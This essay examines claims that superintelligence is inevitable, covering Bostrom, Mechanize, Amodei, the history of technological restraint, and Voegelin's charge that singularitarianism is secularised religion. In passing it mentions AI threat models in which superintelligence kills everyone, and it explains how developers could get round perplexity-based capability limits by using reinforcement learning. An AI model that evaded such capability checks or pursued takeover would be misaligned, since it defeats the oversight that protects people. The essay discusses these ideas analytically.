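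In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the more careful claim that the idea of natural selection was inevitable but its form was not. He argues that if Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both died young, somebody else would have discovered it. He suggests Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, although Lamarck died in 1829, before either man had developed the theory. Kelly thinks nobody else would have presented the theory in the same way or with the same evidence.

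### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a more exact version of the determinist claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease".

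Bostrom's conjecture covers capabilities, such as travelling fast or curing a disease, rather than particular machines, and only those that are important and basic. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits those two adjectives and refers to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which is a much stronger claim. Bostrom sets no date. He thinks that how research money is directed can change when a capability arrives, but that neglected capabilities eventually become so easy to develop that even a tiny effort will produce them.

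He names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A permanent and successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail would therefore be circular, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that the ban will fail.

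Bostrom adds that having a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all. He also considers his view compatible with a rerun of history in which the Industrial Revolution never happens and there is only a slow trickle of inventions. So even if the conjecture is true and covers superintelligence, it does not imply a singularity this century, because the first superintelligence could arrive thousands of years from now and go unused.

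### What Mechanize and Amodei concede

Barnett and his colleagues discuss several apparent counterexamples. They say countries restricted nuclear power because coal, gas and other sources could replace it at little extra cost. They accept human cloning as a genuine counterexample but consider it a weak one, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else has comparable destructive power, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

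After these exceptions, the remaining claim is that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it has no good substitute and offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This is plausible, but much narrower than the essay's title. The situation it describes resembles the game in which a player who races alone gets a payoff of 4.

They also accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Such delays can be long. The first Ottoman press to print Turkish books in Arabic script opened in the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg, though historians dispute whether the main reason was official prohibition or lack of demand. If a delay that long counts as postponing the inevitable, then full automation could be inevitable without anyone now alive seeing it. Barnett and his colleagues clearly think timing matters, since they want to speed up automation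 and expect it to produce cures that would greatly extend billions of lives.

The Cosmos Institute published a point-by-point rebuttal that calls their position "technocalvinism" and objects that it excuses people who accelerate harmful technologies. Its author wants developers to build an AI equivalent of renewable energy, a transformative technology that keeps the future human. This takes up the point about substitutes, since people will find it easier to give up fully autonomous AI if an alternative works nearly as well.

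Barnett and his colleagues doubt that anything will prevent full automation. They point out that a worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. That is a strong reason to expect demand for full automation. But demand is only one of the incentives, and the robots' owners would not bear all the consequences of putting everyone else out of work.

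Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a more qualified position. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably once people had learned to control fire. By powerful AI he means systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work by the million. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January and recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings.

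Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no meaningful way to enforce an agreement with them. He does see a path to "slight moderation", in which democracies deny autocracies advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

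These two views are in tension. If chips are scarce and traceable enough for export controls to hold back a rival, tracking them should also help rivals that agree to restraint check each other's compliance. Amodei thinks that export controls on chips mostly work, which suggests that enforcing an agreement is hard but not impossible. Still, keeping an agreement for decades would be harder than gaining a lead of a few years, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed and smaller data centres are easier to hide.

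Amodei writes that belief in inevitable doom is false and self-fulfilling, and that the odds are good if people act decisively. The forum essay *human agency at stake* argues similarly against Mechanize. It accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that different futures could follow it.

### How historians and sociologists answer determinism

Scholars of technology argued about technological determinism long before AI companies did. Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. The economist Robert Heilbroner examined the remark in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994), a collection of thirteen essays on determinism, reprints his paper. Heilbroner thought that technology does follow a rough sequence, citing simultaneous invention and the rarity of inventions far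 ahead of their time. But he restricted the sequence to societies that want to develop and use such technology. He also thought that determinism belonged to a particular period of history, when capitalism had unleashed technical change and institutions able to guide it were still rudimentary, so stronger institutions could make determinism less true.

In the same collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber separates three ideas that people call technological determinism:

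- Nomological determinism holds that the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want.
- Normative accounts hold that technology seems to run by itself because people have come to judge everything by efficiency and profit.
- Accounts based on unintended consequences hold that technology has effects that nobody planned and nobody can control.

Bimber argues that only the nomological version of technological determinism deserves the name, because people can change their norms and an effect that surprises everyone need not have been inevitable. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize appeal to "hard physical constraints", which sounds nomological, but such constraints limit what people can build without making them build it. They also appeal to "unavoidable economic incentives", which depend on what people value and on the rules under which they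 compete.

Sociologists who study the social construction of technology have examined how particular designs won. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's best-known example is the bicycle. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked the high front wheel because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders considered it dangerous. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle became standard only after a long contest between groups who wanted different things. Philip Brey, in his guide *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, concludes more generally that innovation does not run in a straight line from theory to application to use. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago, not because electricity was bound to win.

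Gas and electric refrigerators both keep food cold, so these histories show that people could choose the form of a technology, but they are much weaker evidence that people could have done without it. A determinist can be right that a technology will arrive but wrong about when it arrives, what form it takes and who controls it. For superintelligence, those questions may matter more than whether it arrives. If it came slowly in the twenty-third century, as many limited systems under public control, Vinge's claim that it would be built would be true, but hardly anyone would call the result a singularity.

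In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe tries to work out when each side is right. He observes that scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's views, and argues that determinism can be true under particular conditions. Someone who studies one design team over five years will find plenty of choice, but over centuries and across many societies, the choices may cancel out if the societies compete. Even if every individual has free will, groups that adopt technologies increasing their military or economic power tend to conquer, outgrow or intimidate groups that don't, and the rest learn to imitate them.

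Japan illustrates both conditions. It made firearms in large numbers during the civil wars of the sixteenth century, but its gun design hardly advanced for two hundred years after the Tokugawa shoguns ended the wars and restricted foreign contact. Japan's rulers could choose whether to improve their weapons as long as no stronger rival could reach them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within twenty years Japan was conscripting a modern army.

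Dafoe's account is the best defence of Vinge's argument, but it also shows the argument's limits. Determinism holds where competition is intense and the technology determines who wins. Rivals regain some choice if they weaken the competition by forming an alliance or signing an agreement they can verify.

### The record of restraint

The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often restraint works. A claim that people stopped a technology can mean that they ended it, that they delayed it, or that too few customers wanted it at the price.

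| Technology | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty of 1972 banned them. The Soviet Union signed and secretly expanded its programme. | Halted in some countries, continued in others |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them. South Africa built six and dismantled them. | Not halted, but spread much more slowly than expected |
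| Human germline editing | A Chinese scientist announced the first edited babies in 2018 and went to prison. | Delayed, with one known breach |
| Human cloning | No one has produced a verified human clone since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. | Delayed so far |
| Supersonic airliners | Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. | Mainly unprofitable |
| Strong encryption | American export controls collapsed in the 1990s. | Briefly delayed at most |

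Biological weapons come closest to Vinge's prediction. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people while the United States kept its promise. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. But restraint can survive a rival's cheating when falling behind does little harm, and the United States lost little by holding back because it had nuclear weapons and its leaders doubted that biological weapons were of much military use.

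Restraint did not prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but it did limit their spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although many others have had the money and skill to build them. Alliances, inspections and the threat of sanctions all changed countries' incentives. Barnett and his colleagues are right that the most powerful states did not give up nuclear weapons, but most states did go without them, which does not fit the idea that nothing can hold a technology back.

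Embryo editing has been easier to restrain because few people would gain from it, since screening embryos already lets most couples avoid passing on a serious genetic disease. Even so, American start-ups were raising money to develop it by 2025. Supersonic airliners are a poor example of restraint. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and a ban on supersonic flight over land kept Concorde off many routes, but it also burned so much fuel that few passengers could afford the fare. Firms are now trying again to build supersonic airliners.

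None of these cases is a lasting worldwide halt to something that offered quick and overwhelming advantages. This supports the narrow version of Mechanize's claim, though half a dozen cases cannot establish a general rule, and technologies that people abandoned early are easy to overlook. AI offers larger and faster gains than cloning or supersonic flight, which makes it harder to restrain. In one respect, though, it is easier to restrain than encryption, which anyone could copy onto a disk. For now, training the most advanced models requires huge data centres and chips from very few suppliers, which inspectors could look for. But because a finished model is easy to copy, an agreement would have to take effect before training.

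### Pauses and agreed limits

A developer can also pause briefly and still compete. Suppose a leading AI company halts its most advanced training for two weeks to repair a security flaw, then resumes. That would refute the extreme view that competition leaves a company no freedom to stop, but it would be weak evidence about longer pauses, such as one of two years while rivals kept going. The company would probably lose only a small part of its lead in two weeks, and it might need the repair in order to continue.

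Rivals could instead agree on limits to how capable their models may become. The limits could rise over time, and each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing the next one. This would be closer to the joint restraint in the two-developer model, and it would restrict the companies less than a permanent halt would.

Such an agreement needs a metric that outsiders can check. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next word, on average, as well as a random pick from ten words that include the right one.

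A limit on perplexity would be easy to get round, though, because developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model better at writing code, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so the model would get no closer to the limit.

In the two-developer model, this weakness lowers q, the chance of catching a cheat. If a company's model can gain dangerous abilities while its perplexity stays the same, inspectors who measure only perplexity will catch very few cheats, and the agreement will again depend on trust. This is a reason to look for better measures or combine several. Even with a good measure, a pact between companies in democratic countries would not bind developers in authoritarian countries, whom Amodei considers the main obstacle.

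### Belief as a cause

People's beliefs about a race can help to bring it about. In one peaceful example, the chip industry adopted Moore's Law as a target. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint road maps of what each generation of chips would require and when. A firm that made lenses or chemicals gained little by being ready years before everyone else and stood to lose by being late, so the firms all worked to the same timetable. Progress eventually slowed despite the planning, and the last international road map in that series appeared in 2016.

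Merton, whose work on multiple discoveries Mechanize cites, also named the self-fulfilling prophecy. His example, from 1948, was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Fisher and Severini make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong incentive to build it first. If it becomes inevitable, they write, it will be largely because "enough powerful competitors" have come to believe that it is. They hope that a better sense of how uncertain the forecasts are would give governments and companies more room to act.

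The payoffs determine how much a developer's beliefs about its rival matter. If the payoff for racing alone is 4, a developer does best by racing whatever it believes about its rival. If the payoff is 2, its best choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to hold back. Two developers who each think the other is less than 50% likely to hold back will both race, and each will then think it was right about the other. Doubt about whether AGI is possible could also change the payoffs, since it gives developers less reason to race. Inevitability that depends on such beliefs is weak, because it would disappear if enough people changed their minds.

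Some people benefit from spreading the belief that technological change is inevitable. MIT Technology Review points to the lecture fees and book contracts of technological prophets, and to the comfort their audiences find in a future somebody has already scripted. Barnett and his colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Dotson (2015) argues that citizens learn from the arrangements of everyday life to see certain technologies as unavoidable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that determinism has consequences when influential people believe in it, whether or not it is true.

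A race can continue after one side has dropped out. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had given up any large-scale attempt in 1942, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found evidence that it had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project because his reason for joining had gone. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

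## Immanentisation and the charge of secular religion

The Cosmos Institute's word "technocalvinism" echoes an old complaint that singularitarians have restated religious hopes in technical language. Some people jokingly call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". The most serious version of the complaint draws on the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who criticised communism, National Socialism and the belief in progress. He died in 1985, before singularitarians had formed a movement, but he argued that certain claims about where history is going must be mistaken, whatever the evidence for them. If he was right, nobody can know that the singularity is humanity's destiny.

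### Joachim's third age

In Christian theology, the eschaton is the final state of the world, beyond ordinary history, when God judges the dead and those he saves live with him for ever. Theologians call this fulfilment transcendent because it lies beyond the world, and call whatever lies within the world immanent. To immanentise the eschaton is to treat that fulfilment as something to be achieved within history.

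Voegelin's argument in *The New Science of Politics* (1952) starts from the first Christians' disappointment when Christ did not return as soon as they expected. The Book of Revelation kept the hope alive by promising that he would reign on earth with his saints for a thousand years. In the fifth century, Augustine dismissed the literal reading as "ridiculous fables". He taught that the thousand years had already begun, as Christ's reign in his church, and would last until the Last Judgement. Meanwhile empires would rise and fall, but political history had no goal of its own.

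Joachim of Fiore, an Italian abbot who died in 1202, gave history a goal again by dividing it into three ages, one for each person of the Trinity. The age of the Father belonged to laymen, and the age of the Son, which began with Christ, belonged to priests. The coming age of the Spirit would belong to monks, who would receive spiritual gifts directly instead of through the sacraments. Joachim's followers expected this last age to begin in 1260, because the Gospel of Matthew lists 42 generations from Abraham to Christ, and a second age of 42 generations, at 30 years each, would last 1,260 years.

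Voegelin thought that modern political movements had inherited four things from Joachim: a history in three stages, the third of them final; a leader who opens the last stage; a prophet who knows the plan; and a community of perfected people who no longer need institutions. He found the three stages in Marx's sequence of primitive communism, class society and final communism, and in the "Third Reich" of the Nazis. Joachim expected God to bring in the new age from outside history. People came to expect history to reach its fulfilment without God's intervention only in the eighteenth century, with the idea of progress.

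According to *Voegelin and our Technological Moment*, an article in VoegelinView by the Lutheran vicar Joshua Pauling, the conservative editor William F. Buckley coined the slogan "don't let them immanentize the eschaton" after reading Voegelin. Young conservatives wore it on badges in the 1960s. As a slogan, it means that people who try to build heaven on earth will do harm. Voegelin believed that too, but he also had an objection that would apply to utopians who did no harm.

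### Why Voegelin called it an error

Voegelin called immanentisation a "theoretical fallacy". People need experience of a thing to say what it is by nature or what it is developing into. Botanists can say what an acorn becomes because they have watched acorns grow. But there is only one history, and nobody has seen the end of it. "The course of history as a whole is no object of experience," he wrote, so nobody can discover its meaning by studying it. Christians who spoke of the end of history were expressing faith. Someone who presents that end as a finding treats a symbol of faith as if it described something observable.

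He thought seven centuries of thinkers had made this mistake because they wanted certainty, not because they were stupid. Christianity offers little certainty, since its only evidence for what nobody can see is faith. People who believe that history has a known destination can feel sure that their lives have meaning and that they are on the right side.

People who quote this argument tend to apply it too broadly. It covers only claims about the meaning or purpose of history as a whole, such as Kurzweil's statement that the growth of order is "the ultimate story of our world". It does not apply to a forecast that machines will outperform human researchers by 2035, because that concerns a limited period and will turn out true or false. Voegelin made a limited forecast himself. He expected an equally widespread reaction against the movements he opposed, and guessed that it would come sooner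 than their power suggested.

The argument also fails if it is extended to every claim about the distant future. Cosmologists have never observed the end of the universe, but they can say something about it by applying theories they have tested on parts of the universe. Those theories give them no reason to regard the end as a fulfilment. Voegelin's argument therefore counts against the idea that superintelligence is the purpose of history, but it leaves open whether superintelligence is coming and whether anyone could stop it.

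### Kurzweil and the six features

Voegelin called the attitude behind immanentisation "gnostic", after ancient sects that sought salvation through special knowledge, or *gnosis*. He listed six features of this attitude in *Science, Politics and Gnosticism*, and The Daily Eudemon reprints the passage in *These Six Traits Make a Person a Gnostic*. The table applies them to the two best-known writers on the singularity.

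| Voegelin's feature | Kurzweil | Vinge |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction with one's situation | Yes, above all with ageing and death | Little sign of it |
| The fault lies in how the world is organised | Only partly | No |
| Salvation from this evil is possible | Yes | Perhaps, but so is extinction |
| The order of being must change in a historical process | Yes, over six epochs | Yes, abruptly |
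| Human action can bring about the change | Yes | People can start it but hardly steer it |
| Someone has the formula and proclaims it | Yes, a law and a date | No formula, only a range of dates |

Kurzweil fits most of the list. In *The Singularity Is Near* he describes the human body as frail, a "version 1.0" that people will replace. His law of accelerating returns makes the course of history knowable, and deliverance comes through accumulated knowledge, which he expects to bring it about in 2045. In a dialogue with Bill Gates, printed in the book, he agrees that people need a new religion, since a main role of earlier religions was to make sense of death. Asked whether the new religion has a God, he answers that it will. *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* (Zimmerman, 2008) quotes him as saying that the universe will "wake up" once people have saturated its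 matter and energy with intelligence, and that this is "about as close to God as I can imagine".

Kurzweil fits Voegelin's account less well in two respects. In the same dialogue he says that the new religion should do without a charismatic leader, which removes one of Joachim's four symbols. He also doesn't share the belief of Voegelin's gnostic that the world is badly made. He thinks evolution has always been moving towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, and he trusts this process, which technology continues, to save him.

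Kurzweil's date resembles Joachim's only in its use, which was to tell readers that a new age was close and when to expect it. Joachim based his date on a symmetry between two parts of the Bible, whereas Kurzweil based his on measurements of what computers cost and how fast they run. People can check those measurements, and they can dispute the step from fast computers to a transformed humanity without appealing to theology.

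### Teilhard and self-deification

The last of Kurzweil's epochs, in which intelligence spreads through the universe, has a Catholic precedent in the work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist. His superiors would not let him publish his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, and it appeared only after his death in 1955. He described evolution as a movement from matter to life to thought. He believed that human minds were forming a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth, which would eventually converge on an "Omega Point" that he identified with Christ.

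VoegelinView's *Voegelin Among the Machines* traces these ideas through computer culture. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan drew on the noosphere when he described electronic media as a shared nervous system. John Perry Barlow, who popularised the word "cyberspace", took from Teilhard the hope that networks would free people from egotism. The physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the Omega Point by name. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that life will take control of the universe as it collapses and carry out unlimited computation in the last moments, enough to resurrect everyone who ever lived by simulating them. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which makes such a collapse unlikely.

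Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion, points out in *Virtual Immortality* (2021) that Kurzweil's early epochs and his final one match Teilhard's stages, though Kurzweil does not credit Teilhard. The match between the early stages is weak evidence of borrowing, because any accurate history of the universe will list matter, life and minds in that order. The shared ending is stronger evidence, because nothing in that history requires the universe to become a single conscious being.

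Zimmerman traces this ending much further back, to the Christian doctrine of *theosis*, which holds that people can come to share in God's nature. In 1515 Martin Luther wrote that God becomes man so that man should become God. Luther saw this as a gift from God that no one could earn. In the philosophy of Hegel, who had trained as a Lutheran theologian, God becomes fully real only as human beings come to understand themselves and the world. Kurzweil goes further than Hegel, since in his version God does not exist yet and machines descended from human technology will bring God about.

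Zimmerman does not reject the idea outright, and he allows that theologians might have to revise their picture if it began to come true. His main worry is moral. Hegel excused great historical figures who trampled on innocent people because he thought they served a higher purpose, and someone who expects the universe to wake up might excuse a great deal more. Yudkowsky's early declaration that he would side with the new minds against humanity shows the worry is not far-fetched. But the worry concerns what believers might do, and they could do it whether or not their forecast was correct.

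### Where the charge fits badly

Many people who take superintelligence seriously expect no salvation from it. Vinge wrote in 1998 that his singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity, and he called self-destruction of some kind "quite a plausible scenario". Yudkowsky eventually reversed his early position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their prediction is apocalyptic in the everyday sense, but it is not immanentisation, because the end they describe fulfils no one's hopes and they want governments to prevent it.

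Some critics answer that predictions of doom are religious too. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, treats both technological salvation and doom as forms of millennial thinking in *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008). The psychological comparison may be fair, since fear can distort judgement as much as hope. But if optimism and pessimism both count as signs of religion, the charge no longer helps distinguish a well-founded forecast from a poor one.

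Others, such as Bostrom and More, do not claim certainty. Voegelin might still have classed More as an immanentiser. VoegelinView's *Voegelin on Gnosticism, Modernity, and the Balance of Consciousness* describes three kinds that Voegelin recognised. Utopians describe a perfect society but not how to reach it, and revolutionaries such as Marx claim to know both the goal and the way. Progressives focus on moving forward and have only a vague idea of the destination. More's open-ended improvement resembles this last kind. Yet the objection that Voegelin considered fundamental does not apply to More, who says that progress may fail and so does not claim to know how history ends.

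Critics who call transhumanists gnostic often mean that transhumanists despise the body, as some ancient sects did. Zimmerman reports a transhumanist's reply that people have always modified themselves, and that wanting a body that suffers less and lives longer is not contempt for having one. This reply is more convincing for medicine and implants than for the hope of leaving the body altogether by copying the mind into a computer.

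### Belief that outruns its evidence

*Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), by the logician Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, makes a more direct criticism, which concerns the evidence for the singularity rather than the ancestry of the idea. It compares the singularity with the miracles of Christian creeds. All are momentous events, far from the present in time, that nobody alive has witnessed. People can believe in such an event because of a proof from secure premises, because of strong empirical evidence, or without either, which philosophers call fideism. The paper concludes that believers in an intelligence explosion are fideists, because the premises of the usual arguments are too doubtful for a proof and the empirical support is missing.

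"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012) explicitly does not conclude that the singularity will never happen. Its comparison with Christianity put Christians in the stronger position, since theologians had spent centuries developing arguments for miracles. Its complaint that believers in the singularity lacked evidence was reasonable in 2012, because no machine did any significant part of AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI now measure how much of that research their systems do, so the claim that AI can help to improve AI rests on observation. The claim that the feedback will run away still goes well beyond what anyone has observed, and certainty about it still has to rest on something other than evidence.

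Hughes identifies a related problem within transhumanism in *Contradictions from the Enlightenment Roots of Transhumanism* (2010). Transhumanists inherited from the eighteenth-century Enlightenment both the belief that reason and science will steadily improve humanity's condition and the belief that people should accept only what the evidence supports. These are hard to reconcile because the evidence does not guarantee that things will go well. The French philosopher Condorcet was untroubled by this conflict. He wrote his account of humanity's unlimited improvement, including an indefinitely longer life, while hiding from the revolutionary government, and he died in its custody in 1794.

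According to Hughes, transhumanists swing between the two beliefs, speaking of a posthuman future as if it were assured but also warning that the same technologies could end the species. He thinks they can keep working for a better future but should stop treating it as promised. This criticism is more damaging to singularitarians than the comparison with miracles, because it appeals to a standard they accept.

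### Is progress borrowed theology?

Like Voegelin, the German philosopher Karl Löwith traced modern hopes to the Bible. In *Meaning in History* (1949), he argued that the modern idea of history as progress is Christian eschatology with God removed. He thought that the Greeks had seen history as a cycle, and that only people raised on a promise of final fulfilment would look for a direction in it.

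Hans Blumenberg disputed this in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that the idea of progress had its own sources. Astronomers had discovered that some questions needed observations over many generations, so knowledge had to grow beyond what one person could hold. Writers in seventeenth-century France had argued over whether modern authors could surpass the ancients. Blumenberg also thought that progress and eschatology differ in structure. In eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, while a believer in progress projects into the future a process already under way within history.

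Blumenberg conceded to Löwith that Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole is for. He argued that when many of them stopped believing the Christian answer, they kept asking the question and stretched the modest idea of progress to answer it. He called this "reoccupation", meaning that later thinkers inherited the question from theology but answered it with ideas of their own. *No Spiritual Investment in the World* (Styfhals, 2019) describes the different remedies that followed from this debate. Voegelin wanted to recover older sources of meaning, whereas Blumenberg thought that people could give the world significance by changing it for their own purposes.

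Under Blumenberg's distinction, Kurzweil's graph of computing power per dollar counts as progress, because it extends a process that engineers can observe. His prediction that the universe will wake up is a reoccupation, because people would infer it from the price of chips only if they already wanted to know the purpose of the universe. Vinge's singularity is harder to classify. It grows out of ordinary technical work, as progress does, but it is supposed to end the human era as abruptly as a divine intervention would.

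The jurist Hans Kelsen, who had supervised Voegelin's doctoral thesis in Vienna, wrote a book, *Secular Religion*, against the habit of calling modern philosophies disguised faiths. He withdrew it from the press in 1964, and it was published in 2012, after his death. Kelsen argued that religion involves belief in God, so a "secular religion" is a contradiction, and that two doctrines can have the same structure but different content. His argument defends Marx, who rejected belief in God, better than it defends Kurzweil, who expects a God to come into existence.

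### Doubts about gnosticism, and a Christian reply

Voegelin's historical claim has held up less well than his philosophical one. He presented Joachim as a gnostic prophet. Riedl (2013), in *Modernita ako imanentizácia eschatónu*, checked this against Joachim's writings, many of which were hard to obtain in Voegelin's lifetime. Joachim advised popes, submitted his works to the church's judgement, and attacked the Albigensians, the one sect of his day that contemporaries linked with the ancient gnostics. The community he planned for the third age had ranks and a spiritual father in charge, and its leader would be a pope who reformed the church from within. Riedl concludes that immanentisation grew out of mainstream church thought and that no hidden gnostic tradition is needed to explain it.

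Critics of transhumanism use the word "gnostic" in two nearly opposite senses. *Voegelin's "Gnosticism" Reconsidered* (Webb, 2005) shows that only the first three of Voegelin's six features match the account of the ancient sects he relied on, in which the gnostics despaired of the world and wanted to escape from it. The last two features describe people who want to perfect the world by their own efforts. Critics call uploading gnostic because it abandons the body, and they call the conquest of the universe gnostic because it remakes matter. Each comparison has some force, but together they do not describe a single doctrine.

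Voegelin came to share some of these doubts. According to Webb, he said at a 1978 conference that he would probably not use the term "gnosticism" if he were starting again, because the ideas he had in mind also came from apocalyptic religion, alchemy, magic and excessive faith in science. VoegelinView's *The Concept of Gnosticism and the Analysis of Spiritual Disorder* urges his followers to drop the concept for the sake of precision. Voegelin had already reworked the thesis in *The Ecumenic Age* (1974), and Riedl finds that version more convincing than the original. The argument that nobody can observe history as a whole does not depend on who the gnostics were, so dropping the label does not affect it.

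Some Christians hesitate over the slogan for a different reason, which is that it implies the eschaton belongs entirely beyond history. But Augustine held that Christ's reign had already begun in the church. The Swiss theologian Oscar Cullmann, writing just after the Second World War, compared the life and death of Christ to the decisive battle of a war that has not yet ended. On this view, the fulfilment has started inside history and will be completed beyond it. St Paul also expected the whole of creation to be set free, not just human souls.

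A Christian who thinks like this cannot object to singularitarians just for expecting something good to happen in this world. They disagree about who brings it and whether people can complete it. Cullmann's theology would be compatible with a campaign to cure a disease, or a machine that helped, but not with a promise that engineering will abolish death and create God.

### The accusation in recent use

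As AI companies have grown more powerful, the charge has become more common. In January 2025 the Vatican issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence. It says that some people look to AI for the meaning they once sought from God, and it calls the attempt to put a human artefact in God's place idolatry. It adds that people who do this are really worshipping humanity, which ends up enslaved to its own work. This is close to what Zimmerman says about self-deification. The note does not predict what AI will be able to do.

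Secular writers make similar criticisms. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires promise a form of salvation, with immortality and endless growth in space, which lets them dismiss present problems as small. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, whom Pauling quotes with approval, calls Silicon Valley's outlook a "silicon paganism". Kingsnorth's phrase contains no argument to assess, but Becker supports his case against Mars colonies and mind uploading with physics and engineering that readers can check.

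The investor Peter Thiel has turned the accusation of false religion against people who want to stop the development of superintelligence. In lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist would win power by constantly warning of catastrophe and promising safety, and he named Yudkowsky as an example of the type. Because the accusation can be made against both people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it, listeners learn from it mainly which side the speaker is on.

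### A good thing on an inevitable tide

Vinge made better use of the comparison by applying it to himself. When he warned in 1998 about pairing a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time", he also admitted he suspected that he had entered the subject because he hoped logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He thought any thinker who denied having such a bias was at best self-deceived.

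Calling a cause both good and inevitable is persuasive because its goodness gives people a reason to help with a clear conscience, and its inevitability assures them that they won't waste their lives on a failure. Voegelin quotes an English Puritan pamphlet of 1641, *A Glimpse of Sion's Glory*, which says that God will bring down Babylon and yet blesses anyone who has "any hand in pulling down Babylon". Mechanize's invitation to engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable" has the same form. In both cases, if the outcome is certain, the help can only affect the timing.

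Vinge added that an outcome is sometimes both inevitable and good. Someone who said in 1970 that computers were bound to become much cheaper, and that this would do people good, was at least right about the price. But the two claims need separate support, because neither is evidence for the other. A reader can test an argument for inevitability by removing every sentence about how good the result would be and seeing how much remains.

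A belief's religious ancestry does not refute it, because true beliefs often have strange origins. *Voegelin Among the Machines* repeats a claim that Olaf Stapledon's novels about telepathic cosmic minds gave I. J. Good the idea of networking computers, and that this fed into the design of the internet. The essay also calls Stapledon the father of the internet, which is a stretch. But even if the whole account were true, the internet would still work. Similarly, if Kurzweil took his last epoch from a Jesuit, that would explain why he believes it without showing that it is false.

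The idea's religious ancestry is a reason to check believers' arguments for motivated reasoning, which means accepting weaker evidence for a conclusion because one wants it to be true. The same check applies to their critics, who may want human minds to be irreplaceable. In Yudkowsky's case, wishful thinking cannot be all that supports the belief that machines could rapidly improve themselves, because he kept that belief after giving up the hope that superintelligence would save everyone.

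Another test is whether a believer's claims could be shown to be wrong. Kurzweil's formula for computing power can be checked against real computers, and by 2025 it was too high by a factor of at least 15. But no measurement could disprove his claim that the universe is destined to wake up, because he can always say that it has not happened yet.

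## Why prediction is said to fail, and what can still be predicted

If people can know nothing about what follows a singularity, nobody can assess Kurzweil's last epoch, or any rival to it. Vinge came to this idea as a novelist. In 1993 he said that "hard" science fiction writers, who try to work out exactly what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led them to expect things in the near future that they could not describe. Vinge later stated the prediction horizon in its strongest form. *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), an interview for Wired magazine, quotes him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

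Vinge gives his favourite illustration in *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that people would be to superhuman minds what goldfish are to people.

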